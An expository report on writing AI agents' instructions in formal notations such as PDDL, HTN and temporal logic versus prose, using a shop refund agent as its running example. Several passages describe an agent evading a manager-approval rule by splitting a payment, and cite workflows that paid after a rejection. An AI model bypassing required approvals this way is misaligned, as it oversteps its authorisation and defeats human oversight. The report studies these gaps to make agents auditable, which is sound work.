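# Formal Task Representations and Natural-Language Instructions for Auditable AI Agents

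## Agent instructions and what it takes to audit them

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over several steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last one. Most agents now run on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on vast amounts of text to generate more text, and their owners usually instruct them in ordinary prose. For example, a shop might write a page of refund policy, or a developer might describe a bug in a sentence. The agent then issues refunds or edits files, and someone eventually has to check whether it followed the instructions.

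Planning researchers, process engineers and roboticists have long written tasks in notations with a fixed grammar and meaning, so that a program can decide whether a plan fits the task. In 1978, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra dismissed programming in natural language as too imprecise. According to *FASTRIC* (Jin, 2025), a later compromise called Attempto Controlled English limited English to sentences that a machine could parse, but lost much of the language's naturalness. LLMs removed the practical obstacle because they can act on any kind of prose, but that doesn't settle whether the people accountable for an agent should want it to work from prose.

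### From instruction to trace

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that drives Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. LLM agents in general use the same cycle. Software around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and information about the environment, followed by the user's message. The model produces either a final reply or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If it requests a call, the software carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a final reply, which ends the turn.

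Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) defines it as all the code that executes between model calls and places the audit evidence there. The model only produces requests for the harness to act on, and whether a record is kept depends on the harness.

A plan is the sequence of actions an agent intends to take, and a trace is the record of the actions it took. In Codex, the plan is free text, entered through a tool called "update_plan" that has one field for the plan and another for an explanation. As Bolin describes it, the agent loop has no step that compares later tool calls with that plan.

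Take a shop's refund agent whose whole instruction is this:

> Check the customer's identity. Refund orders delivered within the last 30 days. Get a manager's approval before refunding more than $500. Use common sense when the shop was clearly at fault.

A customer wants a refund on an order worth $620. The agent might look up the order, check the customer's identity, read the delivery date, send a request to a manager and, once the manager agrees, call the payment tool. The trace consists of these five calls, their results, and the closing message to the customer.

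### Why two competent readers disagree

Anyone who has worked in a shop can read those four sentences easily, but applying them to a case is harder. It is unclear whether the 30 days end when the customer writes in or when the money is sent, and whether the $500 limit applies to the order or to each payment. If the $620 order consists of two items at $310, an agent could refund them separately without ever paying more than $500 at once or asking the manager. The text also supports two readings of the last sentence. One employee might think the shop's fault excuses only a missed deadline, while another might think the sentence is meant to keep customers from having to wait for a manager when the shop made the mistake.

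Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audited the written policies in τ²-bench, a test suite of simulated customer service, and sorted the gaps into five kinds. The refund text manages all five:

- It has nothing at all on some situations, such as a gift that the recipient wants to return.
- It covers a topic but omits the boundary case: a delivery exactly 30 days ago, in another time zone.
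- Two clear rules collide. The order is 12 days old, so the agent must refund it, and the manager refuses.
- A rule depends on a concept that nobody has defined, here "clearly at fault".
- Rules that are clear singly leave their combination open, as with the two payments of $310.

On the seven airline tasks affected by these gaps, GPT-5 succeeded in 32% of trials, compared with 64.5% on the other airline tasks, largely because the policy allowed several readings but the benchmark accepted only one. The retail policy also had gaps, but they were harmless. Changing an order moved it into a status that blocked further changes, so no agent could act on the doubtful reading.

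*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where an expression has more than one meaning, from underspecification, where a request's wording and context together don't determine the actions. The $500 rule is underspecified for the two payments of $310, although every word in it is clear. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes ambiguous instructions with verbs like "finalize", which could mean save or send, and "clear", which could mean archive or delete. In the five cases of conflicting or doubtful wording that the paper groups together, no model pointed out the problem to the user, even when it happened to choose the harmless reading.

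*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on human readers. It uses return requests built around unclear clauses in Amazon's return policy, such as what counts as "unused". Three expert annotators marked which of seven outcomes, from full refund to denial, a service agent might plausibly choose. They disagreed about at least one outcome in nine out of ten tasks. Four language models then handled 400 scenarios, and all four reached the same resolution in only 4.2% of them. That figure needs careful interpretation because, from 60 candidate tasks, the researchers kept the 35 on which a model changed its answer between runs, plus five stable ones. The study therefore measures how far readings diverge once a policy is unclear, but not how often a shop's policy is unclear in daily business.

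### The range from prose to logic

There are many intermediate forms between the refund text and a logical formula, and Jin treats formality as something a designer can increase or decrease. The table shows the approval rule in nine of these forms.

| Form | What it is | The approval rule in that form |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | Prose with no fixed grammar or exact meaning | Get a manager's approval before refunding more than $500. |
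| Checklist | Prose in short, ordered items | 3. Over $500? Ask a manager first. |
| Controlled English | English within a grammar that a program can parse | Every refund that exceeds 500 dollars needs an approval by a manager. |
| JSON template | Named fields in a fixed layout | {"approval_over": 500, "approver": "manager"} |
| Program code | Commands that a computer executes | if amount > 500 and not approved: stop() |
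| Workflow language, such as BPMN | A chart of steps, branches and approvals | A branch at $500, with a manager's task on one arm |
| Hierarchical task network (HTN) | A breakdown of tasks into subtasks by listed methods | "Large refund" becomes: check identity, get approval, pay |
| Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) | Actions with their conditions and effects, a starting state and a goal | The action "pay-large" has the precondition "approved" |
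| Temporal logic | Rules about order and time | No large payment occurs until an approval has occurred |

The rows are not ordered from worst to best. Program code is exact, but a reader may have to search through it to find the rule. The temporal formula states only the rule and gives the agent no help with the job.

A representation is formal because its meaning is defined, and layout alone does not define it. Syntax determines which strings of symbols are well formed, while semantics determines what those strings mean. Most agent software passes data around in JSON. TC39's *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax* defines where the braces, quotation marks and commas go but expressly leaves interpretation to the parties who exchange the data. In the template above, the notation does not settle whether 500 means dollars or cents, or whether "over" includes $500 itself. A field named "notes" could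 also hold the sentence about common sense, word for word, in a file that passes every syntax check. Codex already works this way. In an example Bolin gives, a request to add a diagram to a file is sent inside a JSON object as the same English sentence the user typed.

A formal task representation is a task written in a language whose grammar and meaning are both exact enough for a program to check. PDDL and temporal logic meet this standard, but a checklist does not. A JSON template meets it only if someone has defined what its fields mean and kept prose out of them.

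### What a reviewer asks

Auditability is how far a reviewer can establish what instruction an agent received, what it did and why, and whether its actions matched the instruction. In the refund case, the reviewer asks what the shop told the agent to do, what the agent did, on what grounds it paid, whether the rules permitted the payment, and who approved it.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this property from accountability and auditing. Accountability is the goal that an auditor can determine compliance and assign responsibility, and auditing is the work of reconstructing events from evidence. The paper's list of questions overlaps with the five above and adds whether anyone could have altered the evidence unnoticed. It also allows three verdicts: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record does not permit a decision. The third is necessary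 because if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can decide from the record whether the agent complied, however many events it holds. For example, an auditor cannot check compliance with the $500 rule using a log that has no field for approvals.

This is common. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through an automatic rule checker; the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. With such logs, the reviewer could not test "before refunding" or "within the last 30 days", even if both rules were formalized perfectly. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events to their owners and approvals.

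A recorded approval does not prove that the action depended on it. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) replayed public workflows from n8n, a platform for automating office tasks, and compared what happened when the same person chose Approve and Reject. In four of 59 workflows, the protected action went ahead after Reject. Three of the four never checked the person's answer. The fourth followed its branch for rejections, but that branch set the status to "Approved". All four workflows were formal, executable objects with an approval step, but neither the formal notation nor the step ensured that a rejection would stop the action.

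The question about grounds is the hardest to answer from a log. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, treats an agent's account of its reasons as a claim to test against the records. Even with a complete log, reviewers must still work out which events mattered for a given conclusion, as Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) point out in *LEDGER*.

Engineers also use the terms verification and validation, which are easy to confuse with auditing. Verification checks whether a plan or a system meets its specification. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) express this as checking whether π ⊨ φ, meaning that the plan π = (a₁, …, aₙ), a finite sequence of actions, satisfies the safety property φ. Validation checks whether φ is the property people want. Suppose a programmer encodes the 30-day rule with the dispatch date when the shop meant the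 delivery date. Every refund the agent makes can then pass verification while customers with slow parcels miss out on refunds they were due.

Auditing is also distinct from interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Nian and colleagues treat the unit of an audit as an action that matters to a policy (a payment, a database query, an approval), not the model's internal state. A reviewer can establish that the $620 payment went out without a manager's consent while knowing nothing about the network that requested it, and even a complete map of the network would not show whether the manager had agreed.

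### The case for formal instructions

The argument for writing the refund agent's instructions in a formal language is that a reviewer could then answer most of the five questions mechanically, for every refund instead of a sample. The argument depends on five premises.

1. Checkability: a program can decide whether a plan or trace satisfies the instruction.
2. Faithfulness: the formal version has the meaning that the person intended.
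3. Readability: the people responsible can read the formal version well enough to find its errors.
4. Coverage: the formal language can express everything in the instruction that matters.
5. Adherence: the agent does what the formal version prescribes.

A failure of any one of these conditions weakens the conclusion. Without checkability, the notation takes extra work and only makes the instructions neater. Without faithfulness, the checker returns confident verdicts about the wrong rule, which may be worse than no verdict, and managers who cannot read the notation will not catch the mistake. Poor coverage does less damage, since a formal $500 rule is still useful even if "common sense" stays in English. Adherence is less certain than it seems. In Jin's tests with a scripted maths tutor, ChatGPT-5's score for following the procedure fell from 0.90 at the second most explicit level of instruction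 to 0.39 at the most explicit.

Dantas and colleagues divide the research into three stages: specification, verification and enforcement. These cover four of the five premises in some form, but there is no stage for the human reader. They also gave the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, so none of the five premises is safe to assume.

### The case for free text

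Everyone concerned can read the four sentences, including the clerk, the manager, the customer who complains, and the outside auditor. With a formal version, anyone who can't read the notation has to rely on someone who can to tell them what the agent's orders are.

Prose can also convey the purpose of instructions. The sentence about common sense suggests what the other three are for, and an agent that understands this can handle cases nobody foresaw. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith grant that clear rules are more transparent and predictable and make violations easier to spot. They still generally prefer judgment, because rules fail to anticipate some situations and do harm when an agent follows them rigidly where they don't serve their goal. Their exceptions include cases where errors are serious enough to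 make predictability critical, and a shop might well treat large payments this way. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, likewise asks models to understand people's intentions and values, for use where instructions run out.

Capable models do follow prose instructions, so the case for formal instructions cannot rest on agents ignoring plain English. Deng and colleagues gave three models retail tasks in which a person approved or rejected a specific action. The models carried out none of the 300 rejected actions and completed 293 of the 300 approved ones. They left the other seven unfinished, often by asking for a second confirmation. However, the decisions in that test were explicit, unlike the sentence about common sense. With 100 rejections per model, any one model's true rate of carrying out rejected actions could also be as high as 3.7%.

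That advocate faces a further difficulty, because much of the benefit of formalising a rule may come from having to think it through, which a writer can also do in prose. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that agents succeeded more consistently over repeated runs after the researchers rewrote unclear task descriptions to spell out what counted as success. When Borkakoty and colleagues gave their agents a definite rule for each unclear clause, scores for keeping to the policy rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale. The shop could add one sentence, "the $500 limit applies to the whole order", and settle how the limit applies to the two $310 payments without using formal logic. A person or another model would still have to read each trace and judge whether the agent had followed that sentence.

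## Planning languages, hierarchical task networks and temporal logic

Researchers in automated planning describe a situation as a set of facts, and an action by the facts it requires and the facts it changes. The scheme goes back to STRIPS, a problem solver that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. PDDL followed in 1998 as a common standard, with a STRIPS language at its core.

### Actions as changes to a set of facts

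A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment, and any fact outside the set counts as false. Planning researchers call this the closed-world assumption. An action a has a precondition pre(a), a set add(a) of facts it makes true, and a set del(a) of facts it makes false. Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2019), in *HDDL*, give the usual rule for the state that results from performing a in state s:

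γ(s, a) = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a), provided that pre(a) holds in s

If the precondition of a does not hold in s, γ(s, a) is undefined. Otherwise, applying a removes the facts it deletes, then adds the facts it adds, and leaves the rest unchanged. A plan a₁, …, aₙ starts from a given state s₀ and produces the states sᵢ = γ(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ). The plan is valid if all these states exist and the goal holds in the last one.

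A PDDL problem comes in two files. The domain file defines the kinds of object, the possible facts and the actions, while the task file lists the objects in one case, the starting facts and the goal. For the shop, the domain file holds the refund policy, which a reviewer can read once, and each order gets a short task file of its own. Three actions cover the first three sentences of the shop's text:

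```
(:action check-identity
  :parameters (?o - order)
  :precondition (requested ?o)
  :effect (identified ?o))

(:action get-approval
  :parameters (?o - order)
  :precondition (requested ?o)
  :effect (approved ?o))

(:action pay-refund
  :parameters (?o - order)
  :precondition (and (requested ?o) (identified ?o) (in-time ?o)
                     (imply (large ?o) (approved ?o)))
  :effect (and (refunded ?o) (not (requested ?o))))
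```

Here `?o` stands for any order, and `imply` means "if the order is large, then it is approved". Plain STRIPS has no `imply`, so a modeller would need separate actions for small and large payments, such as "pay-large" in the earlier table. Because a payment deletes `requested`, the agent cannot pay the same request twice. Nothing in the file corresponds to the sentence about common sense.

For the $620 order, the task file lists three starting facts: `requested`, `in-time` and `large`. The goal is `refunded`.

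### Rejecting a plan

Suppose the agent proposes to check the customer's identity and then pay. A validator applies the rule above, one step at a time.

| Step | Facts that hold before it | Unmet precondition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. check-identity | requested, in-time, large | none |
| 2. pay-refund | requested, in-time, large, identified | if large, then approved |

The plan fails at step 2. If `get-approval` is inserted between the two steps, every precondition holds and the last state contains `refunded`, so the longer plan is valid. Planning researchers call this check plan validation, although it is verification in the sense this report has used so far.

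The best-known plan checker is VAL, built for a planning competition where it checked several thousand plans. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe three levels of feedback in *VAL*. By default the program reports only that a plan has failed. A verbose option names the failed action, and an advice option lists the conditions that would have to change. For the refund plan, their advice rules yield two alternatives, making `approved` true or making `large` false. Either would satisfy the precondition, but the shop would accept only one.

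VAL can also repair some plans automatically, for instance when only one action could supply the missing fact. This helps someone correct a plan before the agent starts. But in a trace of the agent's past actions, the missing approval is the auditor's finding, and inserting it would falsify the record.

Under the closed-world assumption, a PDDL validator checking a trace treats any fact absent from the state as false. If the log never had a field for approvals, `approved` is false, and the validator rejects the payment just as it would if the manager had never agreed. The validator has no equivalent of the third verdict that Nian and colleagues allow for records that do not permit a decision, so the auditor has to establish separately that the log would have shown any approval.

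A validator can check a plan regardless of who or what wrote it, so nobody has to trust the language model that produced it. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave language models PDDL files for 360 newly generated tasks and ran every resulting plan through the validator VAL. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps, far too many to check by hand.

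They do have to trust the validator. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that VAL could accept an incorrect plan because it joined object names into a single string, which made some distinct facts look identical. In a shop's approval records, for example, it could mistake Ann's approval of order "a7" for An's approval of order "na7", since both become "anna7". Thousands of competition problems had not exposed the bug. Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote their own validator and used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that it accepts exactly the plans that are valid under the semantics. Their definition of a valid plan takes 50 lines, compared with 224 for the corresponding part of VAL, so a person has much less to read before trusting it. The proof does not cover the parser that reads the PDDL files.

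### Tasks, methods and the decomposition tree

Hierarchical task networks (HTNs) represent the larger job an action belongs to, whereas preconditions apply only to single actions. Tasks in an HTN are either primitive or compound. A primitive task is an action with a precondition and effects, as before. A compound task is only a name, such as "refund", for something the agent accomplishes through other tasks. A method pairs a compound task with a network of subtasks that would accomplish it.

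Formally, a task network is a tuple (I, ≺, α), to which Höller and colleagues add constraints on the variables. I is a set of labels, α assigns a task to each label, and ≺ is a partial order that fixes which labels must come before which others. The labels are necessary because the same task can occur twice in one network. Höller and colleagues designed HDDL, an extension of PDDL, to give planning systems a common language for such hierarchies. In HDDL, the refund task looks like this:

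```
(:task refund :parameters (?o - order))

(:method small-refund
  :parameters (?o - order)
  :task (refund ?o)
  :precondition (not (large ?o))
  :ordered-subtasks (and (check-identity ?o) (pay-refund ?o)))

(:method large-refund
  :parameters (?o - order)
  :task (refund ?o)
  :precondition (large ?o)
  :ordered-subtasks (and (check-identity ?o) (get-approval ?o)
                         (pay-refund ?o)))
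```

Planning starts with a network that contains one task, refunding order 620. The planner picks a method whose precondition holds, here `large-refund`, and replaces the task with the method's three subtasks. Anything that had to happen before the refund must now happen before all three subtasks, and anything that had to happen after it must happen after all three. The planner repeats this until only actions remain, then looks for an order in which the agent can execute them.

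The keyword `:ordered-subtasks` fixes a complete sequence, which is stricter than the shop's text, which does not require the identity check to come before the approval. HDDL can express the looser rule by labelling the subtasks and stating only that the check and the approval both precede the payment.

The replacements form a tree, and the tree contains information that the list of actions lacks. Suppose the customer with the $620 order also asks for a corrected invoice:

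```
handle-request order-620
├─ correct-invoice
│   ├─ 1. check-identity
│   └─ 2. reissue-invoice
└─ refund, by the method large-refund
    ├─ 3. check-identity
    ├─ 4. get-approval
    └─ 5. pay-refund
```

A flat plan would list the five steps without showing why the agent checked the customer's identity twice. The tree shows which task each check belongs to. It also names the method the agent used, which is even more useful to an auditor. Suppose an agent pays a refund of exactly $500 without approval. It may have decided that a refund of that amount did not need approval, or it may have forgotten to ask, and the flat record would look the same in both cases. If the tree shows `small-refund`, the auditor can see that the agent classified the order as small and can ask the shop whether that classification is correct.

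The auditor needs to know where the decomposition tree came from. In a 2025 talk at the hierarchical planning workshop of ICAPS, a planning conference, Roman Barták explained that a validator for hierarchical plans can output the decomposition of a valid plan as a proof. Such a tree shows that the methods could have produced the actions, but not that the agent was using those methods, and several trees may fit the same sequence. Only a tree that the harness records while the agent works is evidence of what the agent was doing at each step. For an invalid plan, Barták added, existing validators report only that it is invalid, which is less than VAL offers for flat plans.

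### How a hierarchy limits the permitted plans

STRIPS-style planning accepts any executable sequence of actions that reaches the goal, whereas HTN planning accepts only sequences that its methods can generate. *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) gives the example of an agent that wants to be in New York but has no driving licence. A STRIPS-style planner may propose that the agent learn to drive, get a licence and set off by car. In HTN planning, a user who finds this absurd can rule it out by writing a driving method that applies only when the agent already has a licence.

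The refund agent is a more serious example. Suppose the shop's software has another action, `split-payment`, for customers who paid with two cards. It turns one large payment into two small ones and therefore deletes the fact `large`. The plan "split-payment, check-identity, pay-refund" now refunds $620 without involving a manager, and a flat validator accepts it because every precondition holds. The plan makes `large` false, as VAL would have advised. The hierarchy excludes the plan because neither refund method contains `split-payment`.

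Matching this strictly also flags harmless behaviour. If a cautious agent asks a manager about a $40 order, the trace does not match `small-refund`, and `large-refund` does not apply. The look-ups of the order and the delivery date in the original trace would also cause a mismatch, unless the methods include them or a program filters them out first.

Some planning systems relax the rule by allowing task insertion, which means the planner can add actions that no method calls for. This helps when the list of methods is incomplete, but it would reopen the loophole for the refund agent, because a planner could insert `split-payment` and then use the method for small refunds. Anyone who relies on a hierarchy to restrict an agent therefore needs to know whether the checker allows task insertion.

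HTNs can also express patterns that STRIPS-style goals cannot. Erol and colleagues compare this difference to the one between context-free and regular grammars. For instance, HTN methods can require an agent to release every hold it places on an account, in nested order and to any depth. STRIPS-style goals cannot express this requirement because a finite list of facts cannot keep track of arbitrarily many open holds.

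### Rules about order and time

An auditor can use linear temporal logic (LTL) to test a single rule on any trace, without prescribing how the agent should do the job. Logicians first defined LTL for sequences that never end, such as the behaviour of an operating system. An agent's trace does end, and De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) examine the version of LTL for finite traces, called LTLf, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. Dantas and colleagues use LTLf in their definition of a safe plan.

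Let a trace have n positions, and let φ and ψ be statements that are true or false at each position. The four operators that matter here have these meanings at position i:

| Formula | Holds at position i when |
|---|---|
| always φ | φ holds at every position from i to n |
| eventually φ | φ holds at some position from i to n |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ holds at some position j from i to n, and φ holds at every position from i to j − 1 |
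| φ W ψ ("weak until") | φ U ψ holds, or φ holds at every position from i to n |

Take "pay" to be true at a step where the agent refunds more than $500, and "approve" to be true at a step where a manager grants approval. The approval rule is then

(¬pay) W approve

with ¬ for "not". A checker evaluates the formula at the first position. The ordinary "until" looks just as natural in English, but it requires ψ to happen at some point. The difference shows on four traces:

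| Trace | (¬pay) W approve | (¬pay) U approve |
|---|---|---|
| $620 order: check identity, get approval, pay | holds | holds |
| $620 order: check identity, pay | fails | fails |
| $40 order: check identity, pay | holds | fails |
| $620 order delivered 45 days ago: check identity, decline | holds | fails |

With the strong operator, the shop would need a manager's approval for every order, even if the agent pays nothing. The two formulas differ by one letter, and a manager who misreads it would approve the wrong rule.

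Even with the correct operator, the formula places no limit on payments after an approval, so a trace that covers a whole day would satisfy it if a manager approved one refund in the morning and the agent paid twenty more. The rule has to apply to each order separately, as the PDDL version does through the parameter `?o`. The formula also permits a payment at the same position in the trace as the approval. If the log groups events by the second, an agent could pay first and receive approval later in that second without violating the rule.

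Where the log ends can also change the result. If it stops too early, "eventually refunded" may fail even though the refund went out an hour later, and "always" and "weak until" may hold only because the violation happened after the log ends. But a violation of the approval rule within the log is final, because no later event can undo it.

De Giacomo and Vardi show that LTLf cannot express rules that require counting in twos, such as "a supervisor reviews every second refund, whatever happens to the others". Their extension, LDLf, adds regular expressions and can express this rule with essentially no extra computation. The third version of PDDL also includes part of temporal logic, allowing constraints on the whole course of a plan and preferences that a plan may violate. VAL handles this version, according to King's College London's *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including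 PDDL3 and PDDL+'*.

### What the checks cost

Some of these checks take a fraction of a second, but for others no algorithm works in every case. The table gives the theoretical results for models without variables, in which each action already refers to a specific order.

| Question | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Is this flat plan valid? | polynomial |
| Does this trace satisfy this LTLf formula? | polynomial |
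| Can these methods produce this action sequence, if they fix a complete order? | polynomial |
| Can these methods produce this action sequence, in general? | NP-complete |
| Can any trace satisfy this LTLf formula? | PSPACE-complete |
| Does any flat plan reach this goal? | PSPACE-complete |
| Do these methods allow any executable plan? | undecidable |

A polynomial amount of time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP-complete problems have solutions that are quick to check, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding them in every case. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these. A problem is undecidable if no program can give the right answer on every input.

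An auditor who examines a record usually faces one of the problems in the table that take little computation. A program can validate a flat plan by testing each precondition once and updating the state. It can check a temporal formula by working backwards from the last position in the record and evaluating each part of the formula once per position. Abdulaziz and Lammich's validator never took more than five seconds on a plan for a competition problem, and usually took a few hundredths of a second.

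Hierarchies make records harder to check. *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a set of methods can produce a given sequence of actions, even if the actions have no preconditions or effects and the hierarchy is only two levels deep. When a trace contains many actions with the same name, and the methods leave their order open, a checker may have to try a very large number of ways to assign actions to tasks. If every method fixes a complete order, as both refund methods do, the problem becomes one of parsing, like checking a sentence against a grammar, and can be solved in polynomial time.

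Another remedy, outside the notation, is for the harness to record which method the agent chose and label each action with the subtask it served. The checker then doesn't have to find the matching and only has to confirm that the recorded tree follows the methods and that the actions were executable in the order the agent took them.

Questions about the policy take more computation to answer than questions about a single record. An auditor might ask whether the rules allow any way to refund $620 without approval. One can check this by giving a planner the goal "refunded and not approved". If the rules prevent such a refund, no plan exists. With `split-payment` in the domain, the planner would find a three-step plan that exploits the loophole.

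Planning researchers call this problem plan existence. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proved it PSPACE-complete, even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) still starts from Bylander's results. The shortest plan can be exponentially long, so an algorithm limited to polynomial space may not have room to store it. Bylander's algorithm tries every possible halfway state and checks each half of the plan in the same way. For plans of up to N steps, it holds only about log N states in memory at a time, but it takes an enormous amount of time.

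How much this matters depends on the size of the policy. The refund model has six facts per order and therefore at most 64 states, which a computer can search instantly. Ten orders treated as a single problem have 60 facts and more than 10¹⁸ combinations. A shop can avoid this growth by checking one order at a time, as long as its rules do not connect orders, as a monthly limit on refunds per customer would.

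Erol and colleagues proved that plan existence is undecidable for HTN planning in general, even without variables and with at most two tasks in any network. In flat planning, a finite number of states makes plan existence decidable, because any plan that returns to an earlier state contains a loop that can be removed. An HTN task may require the agent to pass through the same state many times, so the finite number of states does not bound the length of the search. The proof uses this property to encode a problem about grammars that was already known to be undecidable.

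The problem is semi-decidable, meaning that a search will eventually find a plan if one exists but may run forever if none does. An auditor searching for a forbidden plan hopes to show that the policy has no loophole, but the search is guaranteed to finish only if there is one.

The problem becomes decidable if no task can reappear inside its own decomposition, as Erol and colleagues also showed. The refund task meets this condition and can produce only two sequences of actions, so a person could inspect both. Geier and Bercher proved in *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* (2011) that allowing task insertion also makes the problem decidable, but this removes the restriction on plans that made the hierarchy attractive to the auditor. The assumption that a policy can be checked is therefore safe for policies of this size. It is weaker for large hierarchies whose tasks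 call themselves, so a shop that wants an auditable policy has a good reason to avoid writing one.

### What a passed check proves

Howey and colleagues point out that even a proof that a planner is sound depends on how its authors formulated the semantics. A verdict on the refund plan likewise depends on what the modeller wrote. A valid plan reaches the goal without breaking a precondition if the listed facts are true of the order at the start and each action changes exactly the facts in its definition. The validator doesn't test either condition, and a mistake in translating the shop's text into PDDL would affect both.

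The starting facts come from a program that reads the shop's database. If that program compares the $500 limit with the price of each item rather than the order's total, an order of two $310 items is not marked `large`. Under the closed-world assumption, the order then counts as small, so a payment without approval passes.

The action definitions above also contain a mistake. In the PDDL file, `get-approval` always adds `approved`, as if no manager ever refused. The plan "check identity, get approval, pay" is therefore valid before any manager has seen the request. This simplification may be acceptable in a plan if the agent stops when a manager refuses. When a trace is audited, however, the program that converts the log must count only approvals that a manager granted, and it can be no more accurate than the log. If the refund agent ran on the workflow from Deng and colleagues' study that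 records a rejection as "Approved", the agent would pay the $620 against the manager's decision, the log would contain an approval, and the validator would accept the trace.

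## Task ontologies and the experience of robotics

The refund validator receives `in-time` as a given fact, so it cannot catch a mistake about when the order arrived. The shop, the courier and the customer may also disagree about that date without anyone being mistaken, because each may use "delivered" for a different event. An ontology is a formal vocabulary that fixes the meaning of such words for everyone who uses it, and a task ontology defines the kinds of task, object and role in a field. Roboticists have been writing task ontologies for years, but some of the other formal notations they have used to instruct machines have become much more widely used.

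### What a shared definition settles

An ontology consists of classes, relations and axioms. Classes are the kinds of things in a field, such as orders, parcels and payments. Relations connect members of classes. For example, "contains" connects an order to its items. Axioms are statements that must hold for all members, such as the rule that every refund belongs to exactly one order. A program called a reasoner can draw conclusions from the axioms and report contradictions.

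Suppose the courier leaves the $620 order in a parcel locker on 1 March. The customer collects it on 5 March and asks for a refund on 2 April. The request is late if the refund period starts when the order reaches the locker, 32 days earlier, but the refund is due if the period starts at collection, 28 days earlier. A plan checker cannot settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether `in-time` belongs in the task file.

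The shop can settle it with a definition:

```
LockerDeposit and HandOver are classes of event.
No event is both a LockerDeposit and a HandOver.
An order is delivered at time t if and only if
   the HandOver of its last parcel, to the customer or
   to someone the customer named, happens at t.
```

The program that fills in the task file now has to look for a handover, so this refund is within the deadline. If the courier's software also labels the locker deposit as a handover, the reasoner reports a contradiction. The shop could have chosen the locker date instead. The definition makes all the systems use the same date and lets an auditor look it up, but it doesn't make either choice fair.

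Preconditions or HTN methods have to specify what the agent should do next, because the definition doesn't. They determine, for example, whether the identity check comes before the manager's approval and whether the agent needs an approval at all.

Ontologies also treat missing facts differently from PDDL. Most reasoners for the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard language for writing ontologies, make an open-world assumption, which means they treat an unrecorded fact as unknown rather than false. This suits the auditor's verdict that a record does not permit a decision, but it can hide violations of the approval rule. Suppose an axiom states that every refund over $500 has an approval, and the record contains a $620 refund without one. The reasoner concludes that an unrecorded approval exists, so it reports no violation. To find the violation, the auditor needs a separate check that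 treats an unrecorded approval as missing.

### The IEEE standards

In 2015, the IEEE, an international association of engineers, published CORA, a core ontology for robotics and automation, as standard 1872. The working group had 166 experts from 23 nations, about half of them from educational institutions, and according to R&D World it first had to agree on what a robot is. CORA builds on SUMO, an upper ontology, or vocabulary for the most general distinctions in any field. SUMO divides everything into physical and abstract entities, and physical entities into objects and processes. CORA adds robots, groups of robots, and systems that contain robots.

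Neither ontology had a concept of a task, and Balakirsky, Schlenoff and colleagues (2017) set out to add one in *Towards a Robot Task Ontology Standard*. The nearest concept in SUMO was a process that has a purpose for the agent performing it, but SUMO reserves such processes for biological organisms, so a robot could not have a task. The paper therefore classifies tasks and goals as abstract propositions. A task is then the content of an instruction. Several documents can express the same task, and a robot's behaviour can realise it on different occasions. This helps an auditor by separating the instruction from the actions that are supposed to carry it out. In the paper's draft, a robot has capabilities, and a task depends on the robot and its surroundings and can have constraints and subtasks.

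Balakirsky and colleagues found the word "task" "particularly problematic". Practitioners use "place part" for what the operator wants, for the robot's version of that goal, and for the programmed behaviour that achieves it. Small numerals attached to the paper's terms distinguish these senses. The shop has the same problem with "refund", which can mean the outcome the customer wants, the job the agent received, or the call to the payment tool. The log entry "refund: done" could refer to any of them.

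The IEEE approved the project in February 2017 and published the resulting 30-page standard, 1872.1, in June 2024. According to IEEE (2024), it lists essential terms with their definitions, attributes, constraints and relationships, and also covers how hierarchical planners represent knowledge about tasks. The purpose stated in IEEE's *Draft Standard for Robot Task Representation* (2023) is largely commercial. With a common vocabulary, a factory could combine robots from several suppliers, which might increase competition and lower prices. Balakirsky and colleagues also planned two pilot control systems to test the ontology and a shared repository where an engineer could find a task description that someone in another field had already written, but they did not list auditing among their aims.

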